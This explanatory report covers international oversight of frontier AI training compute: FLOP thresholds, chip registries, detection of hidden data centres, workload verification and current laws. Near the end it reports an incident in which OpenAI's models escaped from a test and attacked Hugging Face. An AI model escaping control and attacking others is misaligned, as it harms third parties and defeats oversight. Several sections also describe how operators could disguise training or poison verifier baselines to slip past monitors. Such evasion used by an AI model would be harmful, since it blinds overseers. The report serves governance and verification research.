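# International oversight of frontier AI training compute: the institutional options

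## What would be overseen, and who could do the overseeing?

Companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems by running tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips process text, images and other data, and adjust the numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It has grown so fast that only a few companies can pay for a frontier training run, meaning a run at or near the largest scale yet attempted.

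Many proposals for governing AI across borders start from the hardware used in frontier training runs. Chips are physical and expensive, few firms make them, and a government that knows where they are and how they are used knows a good deal about who can build a frontier model. International oversight of training compute would use that knowledge to hold developers in several countries to a limit, or at least to make them report what they train. The overseers could be single states, bodies to which states hand over powers, or rivals who watch each other because no higher authority can do it.

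### Counting the compute in a training run

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer passes a piece of data forward through the model, compares the output with the right answer, works backward to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly. It repeats this across trillions of words and word fragments (tokens). Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and each multiplication or addition counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Chip makers often write this as "FLOPS", which is easy to mistake for a total number of operations.

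The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for companies that come under the EU's AI Act, gives a formula for the total:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieve. In practice, U is well below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

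*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a rule attaches extra duties to a training run. A developer would need roughly 32,500 Nvidia H100 chips to reach that threshold in 90 days, assuming the chips run at 40% of their peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At that rate, each chip performs about 3.08 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (7.776 million seconds), and dividing 10²⁶ by that number gives the chip count.

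The formula multiplies its terms, so more of one can make up for less of another. With 180 days instead of 90, the same developer needs about 16,250 chips. If the chips reach only 30% of their peak performance, the 90-day run needs about 43,300 chips. An inspector who has counted the chips in a building therefore knows how fast its owner could reach a threshold, but still has to find out how long the chips ran and what they were used for.

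Even the peak speed depends on sparsity and number format. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS in the 16-bit format common in training, with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of its computing cluster, explains that this figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip part of the arithmetic. Without sparsity, the speed halves to the 989 teraFLOPS (9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) used in the example. The chip runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. The Commission tells developers to count operations equally at every precision, so a developer who trained in 8-bit and still got 40% of peak would cross 10²⁶ with half the chips.

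A developer can also estimate the total from the design of the model. For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the Commission gives the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token, roughly two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. One of the Commission's examples is a small model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens. An overseer can compare this estimate with the total from the data centre's logs and ask the developer about any gap.

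Neither route is exact, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate. For a run reported at 10²⁶ FLOP, an error of 30% equals the output of nearly 10,000 of the 32,500 chips over the full three months. A rule can still use such estimates to separate very large runs from the rest, but not to settle a dispute over a run just below the threshold.

### Why chips give an overseer a handle

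Training also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for overseeing the chips instead. It argues that compute has four useful properties: an overseer can detect it, deny people access to it and measure it, and its supply chain is highly concentrated.

Detection works because large runs need large buildings and a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues put the power draw of an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, so the 32,500 chips in the example would draw about 41 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking. They also cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had more than 100 megawatts of capacity in 2023. They note that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that most large data centres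 house ordinary servers, while a satellite image does not show which kind of hardware is inside. Finding the building also does not show what the chips are running, and how far an overseer can check that is a separate technical problem.

How easily a training run can be detected depends on where the compute threshold is set. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 had the capacity of 15 million H100s. The 32,500 H100s in the example, which run at 10²⁶ FLOP, are about one in 460 of that stock. Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP possible by 2030. On the example's assumptions, that would take about 65 million H100s, over four times the January 2026 stock, which nobody could hide. A fixed threshold therefore gets harder to police every year that the stock grows, because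 a run at the threshold uses a smaller share of it.

Exclusion is simpler, because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and only one customer can use it at a time. Most developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which can cut a customer off. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold, since anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. An inspector can also count chips and look up their specifications, whereas nobody has a good unit for measuring a research team's talent.

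The supply chain matters most for the choice of overseer, because it runs through a few firms that answer to a few governments. The counts below come from different years. Those for lithography machines are from Sastry and colleagues in early 2024. For chip fabrication, International Business Times gives a round figure for 2026, which is close to the share that Sastry and colleagues report for 2020. The counts for designers and owners come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, and are largely estimates because most companies do not publish their sales.

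| Step | Firms | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | One: ASML | Early 2024 | Sastry and colleagues |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC, with nearly 90%; Samsung made most or all of the rest in 2020 | 2026 (TSMC) | International Business Times; Sastry and colleagues |
| Design of AI chips | Six main designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei, Cambricon | Current list | Epoch AI |
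| Ownership of AI chips | Five firms hold 71%: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Frontier training | Five to ten companies | 2024 | Belfield |

Belfield compares the AI supply chain with the nuclear trade. Many steps of the AI chain have one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59. Ownership of AI compute has also become more concentrated. The five largest owners' share was 63% in early 2024.

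Two of the six designers, Huawei and Cambricon, are Chinese, and any government that uses the supply chain to put pressure on others gives them a reason to build their own. Sastry and colleagues list that incentive among the risks of the whole approach. They also mention a minority view that a determined manufacturer could make high-end chips without ASML's best machines, though much less efficiently. A new supplier would need years and a great deal of money, so the supply chain seems likely to remain a source of leverage for some time, though probably not for as long as a treaty is meant to last.

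### What a FLOP count leaves out

One long training run followed by release describes older models better than current ones. Developers now also use compute for reinforcement learning. After pre-training, the first stage, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model toward whatever scored well. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts. An estimate that multiplies parameters by pre-training tokens leaves out all the compute used for reinforcement learning.

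The Commission asks developers for a cumulative total. As a general rule, they should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data that they then discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. By the same reasoning, failed attempts in reinforcement learning should count too. But developers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score those attempts. They can also leave out the training of the "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model may therefore have much of the large one's ability, even though its reported compute is a tiny fraction of what the large one used.

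Counting training compute does not capture what happens when people use the model. Sastry and colleagues note that a developer can run many copies of a language model in parallel and pick the best answer, getting results from a smaller model that would otherwise require a larger one. A system built on a model below the threshold can then perform like one above it. Running finished models also takes up most of the hardware. The estimates they collected, which are several years old, put its share of machine-learning work at 60% at Google, measured by energy use, and at 80% to 90% according to Nvidia. A single copy may need only a few dozen chips, so once a model's parameters have leaked or its developer has published them, an overseer of large data centres has little control over it.

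Specialised models can also be dangerous in one field on very little compute, and better algorithms lower the compute a given level of ability requires. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved enough, if developers learned to spread training over many sites, or if larger runs stopped producing better models. He defends the threshold on grounds of timing. Governments would prefer to regulate by what a model can do, but they often learn that only after training, when someone may already have stolen the model, whereas the number of operations is available beforehand. This seems to me a good reason to use compute to decide which runs deserve a closer look, but it doesn't support treating 10²⁶ FLOP as the point where danger begins.

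### The five tasks of an overseer

Any system of oversight has to do five things: set a rule, find the chips, check what they are doing, judge whether there was a breach, and respond to it. Setting a rule means choosing a compute threshold and deciding whether reinforcement learning and synthetic data count toward it. The search for chips has to cover both the capacity that owners have declared and any they have not. An accused party can usually dispute a finding of breach, because the compute estimate has a 30% margin of error and there is disagreement about what it should include. The response could be a fine, a halt to the run, a refusal to sell more chips or, between rivals, a return to unrestricted training.

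One body can hold nearly all of these powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from developers, evaluate their models, order a model withdrawn from the market and, since August 2026, impose fines. Belfield's scheme would divide the powers. National regulators would license and supervise their own companies, an International AI Agency would monitor the regulators, and states that export advanced chips would refuse them to any country whose regulator the agency had not certified. The agency would depend on other states to act on its findings.

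### Three arrangements, and what a regime is

In the first arrangement, individual states do the overseeing, each acting alone. A state can regulate the companies and data centres on its territory. If it hosts a firm that others depend on, it can also regulate activity beyond its borders. The literature review *International AI Institutions* calls this unilateral extraterritorial regulation and gives export controls on the chip supply chain as an example. Such rules affect foreign developers without their governments' agreement.

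A second possibility is for states to give defined powers, such as inspecting, certifying or licensing, to a delegated body. The review distinguishes full organisations with a founding document, like the World Trade Organization, from secretariats that mainly help the parties carry out a treaty, like the small support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention. Depending on the powers the parties gave it, a delegated body may also be a common authority, meaning that they have agreed to accept its decisions as binding.

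The remaining arrangement has no common authority. Rival states, or competing companies, limit themselves on condition that the others do the same. Each watches the others with whatever means it has, judges for itself whether they have cheated, and responds on its own.

Scholars of international cooperation call such arrangements regimes. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defined a regime as the "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures" on which the parties' expectations converge in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right; for training compute, one might be that a reckless run in one country endangers people in others. Norms are general rights and obligations, which might include a duty of states to warn each other of the largest runs. Rules are specific instructions and prohibitions,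 and one might set the threshold for that duty at 10²⁶ FLOP. Procedures are the ways members make and carry out joint decisions, which might include a yearly vote on the threshold. Krasner counts a new rule as a change within a regime, and a new principle or norm as a change of the regime itself. Any FLOP threshold will need regular revision, and members could revise it many times without renegotiating the principles and norms behind it.

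Krasner's definition also includes unwritten understandings. A treaty regime is narrower. It consists of the rules, procedures and any organisation that states set up by treaty in one field. Following the political scientist Robert Jervis, Krasner does exclude restraint that rests only on short-term interest, such as the limits that both sides kept to in the Korean War. If two governments held back from a huge training run because neither had the chips, they would have no regime between them, and their restraint would end once they got the chips.

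Scholars disagree about whether international regimes change anything. Susan Strange, whose objection Krasner reports, thought that so-called regimes collapse as soon as power or perceived national interest shifts. Krasner's own volume leans toward a middle position, in which regimes matter when states acting separately would all end up worse off than they need to be. He sees no room for a regime where each state cares only about its lead over the other, and Jervis found few regimes in security. The prospects for an agreement between rivals therefore depend a good deal on their motives. They have something to gain from a limit that binds them equally if both fear an accident with a frontier model, but not if each wants only to stay ahead.

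Discussions of a "treaty on AI" often confuse two independent questions, whether states agree the rules by treaty and who has the power to check and decide. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes with an organisation that carries out inspections, but the Biological Weapons Convention, also a treaty, has no inspectorate. The United States and the Soviet Union signed binding limits on strategic arms and relied heavily on their own satellites to check them. A state that controls the export of a vital chip can check and decide a great deal without a treaty. The G7 and the G20 bring governments together but have neither a founding treaty nor the power to inspect.

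Different bodies can also do the checking and the deciding, as in nuclear safeguards, where inspectors report and states decide how to respond. *International AI Institutions* observes that United States policy has been moving from treaties toward nonbinding agreements, and that states in general now prefer adapting existing institutions to founding new ones. Even a nonbinding limit on training runs would need someone to count the chips.

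## What can an overseer check about the use of chips?

An overseer can enforce limits only on chips it knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from this point and divide the technical work into three problems: tracking new chips, finding existing undeclared chips, and ensuring that monitored chips aren't used in a forbidden training run. They compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, or for ways to verify them, and found that the proposals focus mostly on chips already being monitored. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, they expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

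The sub-problems depend on one another. If every new chip goes straight into a monitored data centre, the overseer has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. If some chips are still diverted on the way from the factory, the overseer has to keep searching. If the search fails, even perfect monitoring covers only the chips their owners declared.

### Tracking new chips

The usual proposal is a chip registry. The manufacturer gives every AI chip an ID and reports the chip to the registry, and each later owner reports where the chip is and when they sell or scrap it. The overseer can then follow the chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a rack in a monitored data centre, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium.

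Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry. Only three include inspections inside chip factories, among them *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). This is surprising, because a registry built on the manufacturer's own reports misses whatever the manufacturer leaves out, while an inspector in the factory can count the output and compare it with the entries. An overseer can also check the registry against memory shipments. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that frontier AI chips need. If those three shipped enough memory for a million chips and the registry lists 800,000, the difference needs an explanation.

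These checks require access to private companies, which their governments would have to grant. Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, would require chip factories, chip buyers and the data centres that house the chips to register with their government and submit to inspections. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares these duties with the American rules for addictive medicines. Its guess is that the registration and inspection rules would raise chip prices by a few percent.

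*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. It rates chip registries as "near-term", meaning that they need engineering work but no new research. Investigators can already search customs data for smuggling routes. Giving each chip an identity that nobody can copy to another chip is harder. One candidate method uses the tiny manufacturing differences between chips as a fingerprint, but its security still needs study.

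A registry records where a chip should be, and a timing test can check the entry. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Using several servers narrows down the location. Brass and Aarne, whose 2024 study Ansari draws on, thought that a few dozen servers would be enough and that setting up and running the system for several years would cost less than $1 million. Lawmakers in the United States have proposed tracking chips. The timing test does not show what a chip is computing.

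Koopmanschap and Barten think that a registry, a ban on transfers to outsiders and control of the factories would solve this sub-problem today, since in the worst case governments could stop production. Their judgement is about engineering and leaves out law, commerce and sovereignty, and a halt at TSMC would hurt nearly every government whose consent the overseer needs. The concentrated supply chain is also less help in counting any chips that Huawei and Cambricon have made in China, because that would require access to Chinese factories. A secret factory for frontier chips is a smaller worry, because Koopmanschap and Barten consider one infeasible at present, and it would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

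### Searching for undeclared chips

If a registry opened tomorrow, millions of chips would already be in use. Their owners would declare most of them when they joined the agreement, and the overseer would have to judge whether the declarations were complete.

An overseer can start with sales records and company documents. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. (These figures count chips, whereas the 15 million given earlier for January 2026 measured capacity in H100-equivalents.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden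 cluster could then contain at most roughly a million chips, which is still about 30 times the 32,500 in the example.

Knowing who owns the chips does not tell an overseer where they are. Epoch's separate catalogue of frontier data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, gives the locations of facilities holding about three million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%. The catalogue includes only large sites that Epoch could confirm from public sources. A government with an intelligence service should be able to locate more, though nobody outside such a service can say how many more.

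From above, the cooling equipment gives a data centre away. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how this sign fades as the facility gets smaller:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size, about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
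| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few outdoor condensers beside a 12-metre container | Ordinary commercial air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or some 10,000 H100s. The evidence for that number is thin. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit rests on this one analysis and that a more determined search might find smaller sites.

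Electricity records offer a partly independent check, provided that utilities cooperate. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide used more than 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and the United States had 137 large cryptocurrency mines. An inspectorate could work through a list of sites this large. It could hardly check every site using 0.1 MW, because the same study counted 10,000 to 30,000 data centres at that level, and millions of ordinary American businesses use comparable amounts of power.

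These limits assume that owners are not hiding anything. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 32,500 chips in the example. So a government today cannot be sure from satellites and power records alone that its rival has no secret site able to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three months.

People may know about violations that satellites cannot detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. According to the paper, whistleblower programmes and interviews are simple enough to begin with little preparation. It is unclear how well either would work, because that depends on how many people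 know of the violation and how loyal they are. Whistleblowers also need a reporting channel that their own government can't shut down. Small sites are again harder to check, since they employ fewer people who could talk.

### How a threshold erodes

If better algorithms improve training efficiency by a factor of *g* each year, a model that takes C₀ FLOP to train today will take C₀ / *g*ᵗ after *t* years. At a threefold gain per year, the requirement falls by a factor of 27 in three years, so a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴. The table shows the results for three rates of improvement, assuming H100s running at 40% of peak speed and the server power given earlier.

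| Efficiency gain per year | Compute after three years | H100s for a 90-day run | Server power | Time until 10,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 4,100 | 5.2 MW | 20 months |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 1,200 | 1.5 MW | 13 months |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 150 | 0.2 MW | 8 months |

All three rates are assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten say that how long today's methods will last depends on the pace of progress, but they do not estimate that pace. Progress of sixfold a year rather than threefold makes an eightfold difference after three years, so even a modest disagreement about the rate leads to very different forecasts. There may also be no single rate, because a new method can save a lot of compute on one kind of task and little on another, and savings measured on small models may not carry over to large ones.

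Developers can also get around a threshold through distillation, extra computing during use, or fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Ansari reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model. Ansari also quotes Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

Even at the slowest rate in the table, the run falls below the satellite limit within two years. A developer who accepts a longer run can get below it sooner, since 10,000 H100s can already reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days. But the table only covers repeating today's training run later. Building the most capable model of 2029 will presumably still require a very large cluster, which an overseer has a good chance of finding. The models most likely to escape detection are those that match an earlier frontier,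 and whether that is tolerable depends on how dangerous the earlier frontier was.

An agreement can lower its compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, but smaller runs are harder to detect. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes only 325 H100s for 90 days. Satellites could not detect violations of such a limit even on its first day, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on the registry. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size needs 325,000 H100s for 90 days and would be hard to hide, but with a limit that high, efficiency gains would sooner let developers train the models the ban is meant to prevent without exceeding it.

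Spreading training over many sites would make detection even harder, because each site could be small. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier models. It would weaken a chip registry less than satellite monitoring, because a registry lists chips wherever they are.

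### Confirming a workload without seeing the model

In a data centre that the overseer knows about, the simplest approach is to switch the chips off and check that they stay off. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras can already do this. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification tools would let them restart. The chips that train models also serve them to millions of users, and few governments would give up that service for long.

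To keep its chips running, the operator declares what they are used for, such as answering users' questions with an approved model. The inspector has to confirm this without learning the model's weights (its parameters) or the code, which the operator and its government count among their most valuable secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that further assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and that protecting this information leaves more doubt.

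The leading proposal for a declared training run relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the contents. Shavit set out the basic scheme in 2023, and Baker and colleagues develop a version for rival states. It would go roughly like this:

1. During training, the operator saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and hands over the hash of each copy, along with hashes of the code and data. The files themselves stay in the building.
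2. Later, the inspector picks some intervals at random.
3. The operator loads the saved weights, code and data for those intervals onto a small cluster that both sides have secured and neither controls alone.
4. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, repeats the training steps, and compares the result with the next saved copy. It reports only whether they match.

The inspector needs to repeat only a small part of the training run. If a share *f* of the intervals is false, *k* random checks find at least one false interval with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. When 5% are false, 59 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. When 1% are false, the same chance requires 299 checks. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is divided into 10,000 intervals, repeating 59 of them takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which about 190 H100s could do in 90 days.

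This calculation assumes that repeating a step shows conclusively whether it was reported honestly. But honest runs can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, which *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking outsourced training, takes into account. The checker has to allow a margin of error that is too small for a cheat to exploit. *OVIG* also requires the model's owner to publish the starting model and the training data, which no frontier developer would do. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) comes closer to what an inspector needs. The provider records hashes at the boundaries between blocks of the model's layers, and the customer later chooses which layers and steps to check. A secure enclave, a part of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot access, then repeats the work. Both systems are designed for customers who do not trust the company training a model for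 them, and cheating would be much harder to prevent if the trainer were a government with its own engineers and access to the machines.

Companies are also working on this. Amodo, co-founded by Thomas Milton, reruns parts of a workload and compares the outputs, so that an auditor can confirm that a data centre is running an approved model and not training a new one. Milton discussed verification technology on the podcast *80,000 Hours* on 23 October 2026. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that Lucid Computing is building software for secure enclaves that would tell an outsider only whether a chip is running a given model or training. Neither product can find a hidden data centre, and both need the inspected party's cooperation.

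An inspector who repeats the declared work still can't tell whether the chips also did something else. To find out, the inspector adds up the declared compute and compares the total with an estimate of what the chips did, based on their power use or the traffic between them. Even a small gap can hide a violation. In the example, 1% of what the 32,500 chips do in 90 days is 10²⁴ FLOP, which equals the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The European Commission's margin of error is 30%. Baker and colleagues list accurately modelling a cluster's expected performance and power use as an unsolved problem.

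### Sensors on the power cable and the network

Experiments in 2026 have made some progress with power signals. Chips draw current in different patterns when training a model than when answering questions, and Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to tell the two apart. A verifier can fit a classifier to examples of both permitted and forbidden work, or record only permitted work on the operator's own machines and raise an alarm whenever the signal departs from the recordings.

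Two studies used classifiers to distinguish training from other work. Gargiulo and Kulp's was 97% accurate on types of model that were not in its examples, and Rahman and Tajdari's was 98% accurate across nine kinds of chip, using the chips' own readings. Detection fell sharply when training was disguised in some ways that the examples did not include, to 43% in the worst case, though Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of their loss with an additional test.

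*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether a monitor can detect training from the current a chip draws. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, trained models and answered requests. A monitor that had learned only from recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

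This is the best published evidence that an outsider can spot hidden training without looking inside the chip, but it comes from one chip and a model of 168 million parameters. A frontier run involves thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate a cluster of 32,500 chips would produce about 3,700 false alarms an hour. An inspector would combine the signals from many chips, but nobody has shown how well that works.

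The recordings are also a weak point. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making the recordings, the monitor can miss later training without raising false alarms on permitted work, so the verifier has no sign that anything is wrong. He did not test an operator who keeps adjusting a disguise until it gets past the monitor.

Devices on the network could supply different evidence. Baker and colleagues propose taps that would intercept the data chips exchange, and that both sides would examine beforehand. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests hashing and time-stamping everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The inspector would hold the hashes while the content stayed with the operator, who would later have to show, on request, that the declared work accounts for this traffic.

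Engineers have gone further in verifying the answers of a finished model, for which they have built a working cryptographic proof. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, proves that a particular model produced a particular reply, without revealing the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Verifying the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds. Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much computation per chip as running the model.

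With that overhead, an operator could prove a sample of its replies but not all of them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic says such proofs could help to verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements". They would support a claim that a data centre is serving an approved model, but they would not show what its other chips are doing. In 2023, Shavit judged such cryptographic proofs too inefficient for training, so his scheme relies on a jointly trusted cluster.

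### Functions built into chips

The chip is the best place to count operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging. Ansari considers them weak against a hostile owner because software can reach them through the chip's firmware. Petrie and colleagues propose a separate processor in a sealed enclosure that would monitor all data entering and leaving the AI chip, count the operations, and erase its secret keys if anyone broke the seal. In another of Petrie's designs, thousands of small circuits across the chip would stop it from working unless an authority kept renewing its licence.

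Ansari classes both designs as still needing research and development. Secure enclaves exist on the H100, but by Ansari's account they cover only one chip at a time, not a whole training cluster. In general, the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, while those ready for use, such as cloud companies' billing records and export controls, suit a government dealing with its own companies.

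How secure the hardware has to be depends on who owns it. A company trying to avoid a fee will mostly attack the software. A state has laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits, but it could hardly do this to thousands of chips one by one. Ansari therefore thinks it is enough for tampering to leave traces that an inspector can find later. The greater danger from states is a flaw planted during design or manufacture, which would end up in every chip of that type. This is awkward for an agreement between the United States and China, since American companies design most of the chips that both sides would have to trust. Free Times links Chinese distrust of Western verification technology to a 2025 dispute that followed a suggestion by American lawmakers to track AI chips and disable them remotely.

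Leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the on-chip functions, by an estimate that Ansari cites, and enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use. If efficiency tripled each year, fewer than 80 H100s could do the work of the 32,500 in the example after five and a half years, and older chips without the new functions would be enough. Network taps and power sensors look more useful for any agreement in the next few years, because Baker and colleagues expect that some versions could be fitted to chips already in use. They also warn that operators will probably be able to get around both these devices and the on-chip functions until research makes substantial progress.

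## Which governments already regulate training by the compute it uses?

California, South Korea and the European Union attach duties to models trained above a compute threshold. New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027, and a presidential order did so across the United States until January 2025. Developers count their own training operations, and no law in force relies on the sensors, network taps or on-chip counters that engineers are still developing. Ansari examined the presidential order, the EU's AI Act and Britain's voluntary testing scheme, and found no independent technical check on the reported figures in any of them. The American state laws don't provide for one either.

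### The presidential order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, did much to make 10²⁶ FLOP the usual threshold. It required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above that threshold, including planned ones, and to report how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP.

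The order also covered large data centres and, as Belfield notes, large computing jobs that American cloud companies ran for foreign customers. According to Ansari, a cluster counted as large if it could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and its network carried more than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at the peak speed used earlier. The owner of the 32,500 chips in the example would therefore not have had to report them as a cluster, although they can reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A cluster just large enough to report would take 29 days.

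President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He could do this alone because Congress had never voted on the order. Ansari takes the order as evidence that governments can administer compute reporting, but concedes that nobody tested the reports against a developer who wanted to cheat. None of the state laws that followed requires notice of a planned training run.

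### Three states with one definition

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's database of AI laws, 2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past this threshold. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

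Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. The act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers also send the Office a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, generally every three months.

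California's act uses its compute threshold only to determine which companies have duties. Developers do not have to report their FLOP counts or notify the state before starting a training run. The act creates no inspectors, so enforcement depends on what companies publish, on employees, whom the act protects when they report dangers, and on the Attorney General, who alone can sue.

California's definition of an incident is also narrow. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 AI agents were involved. No injuries are known, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way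 that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe.

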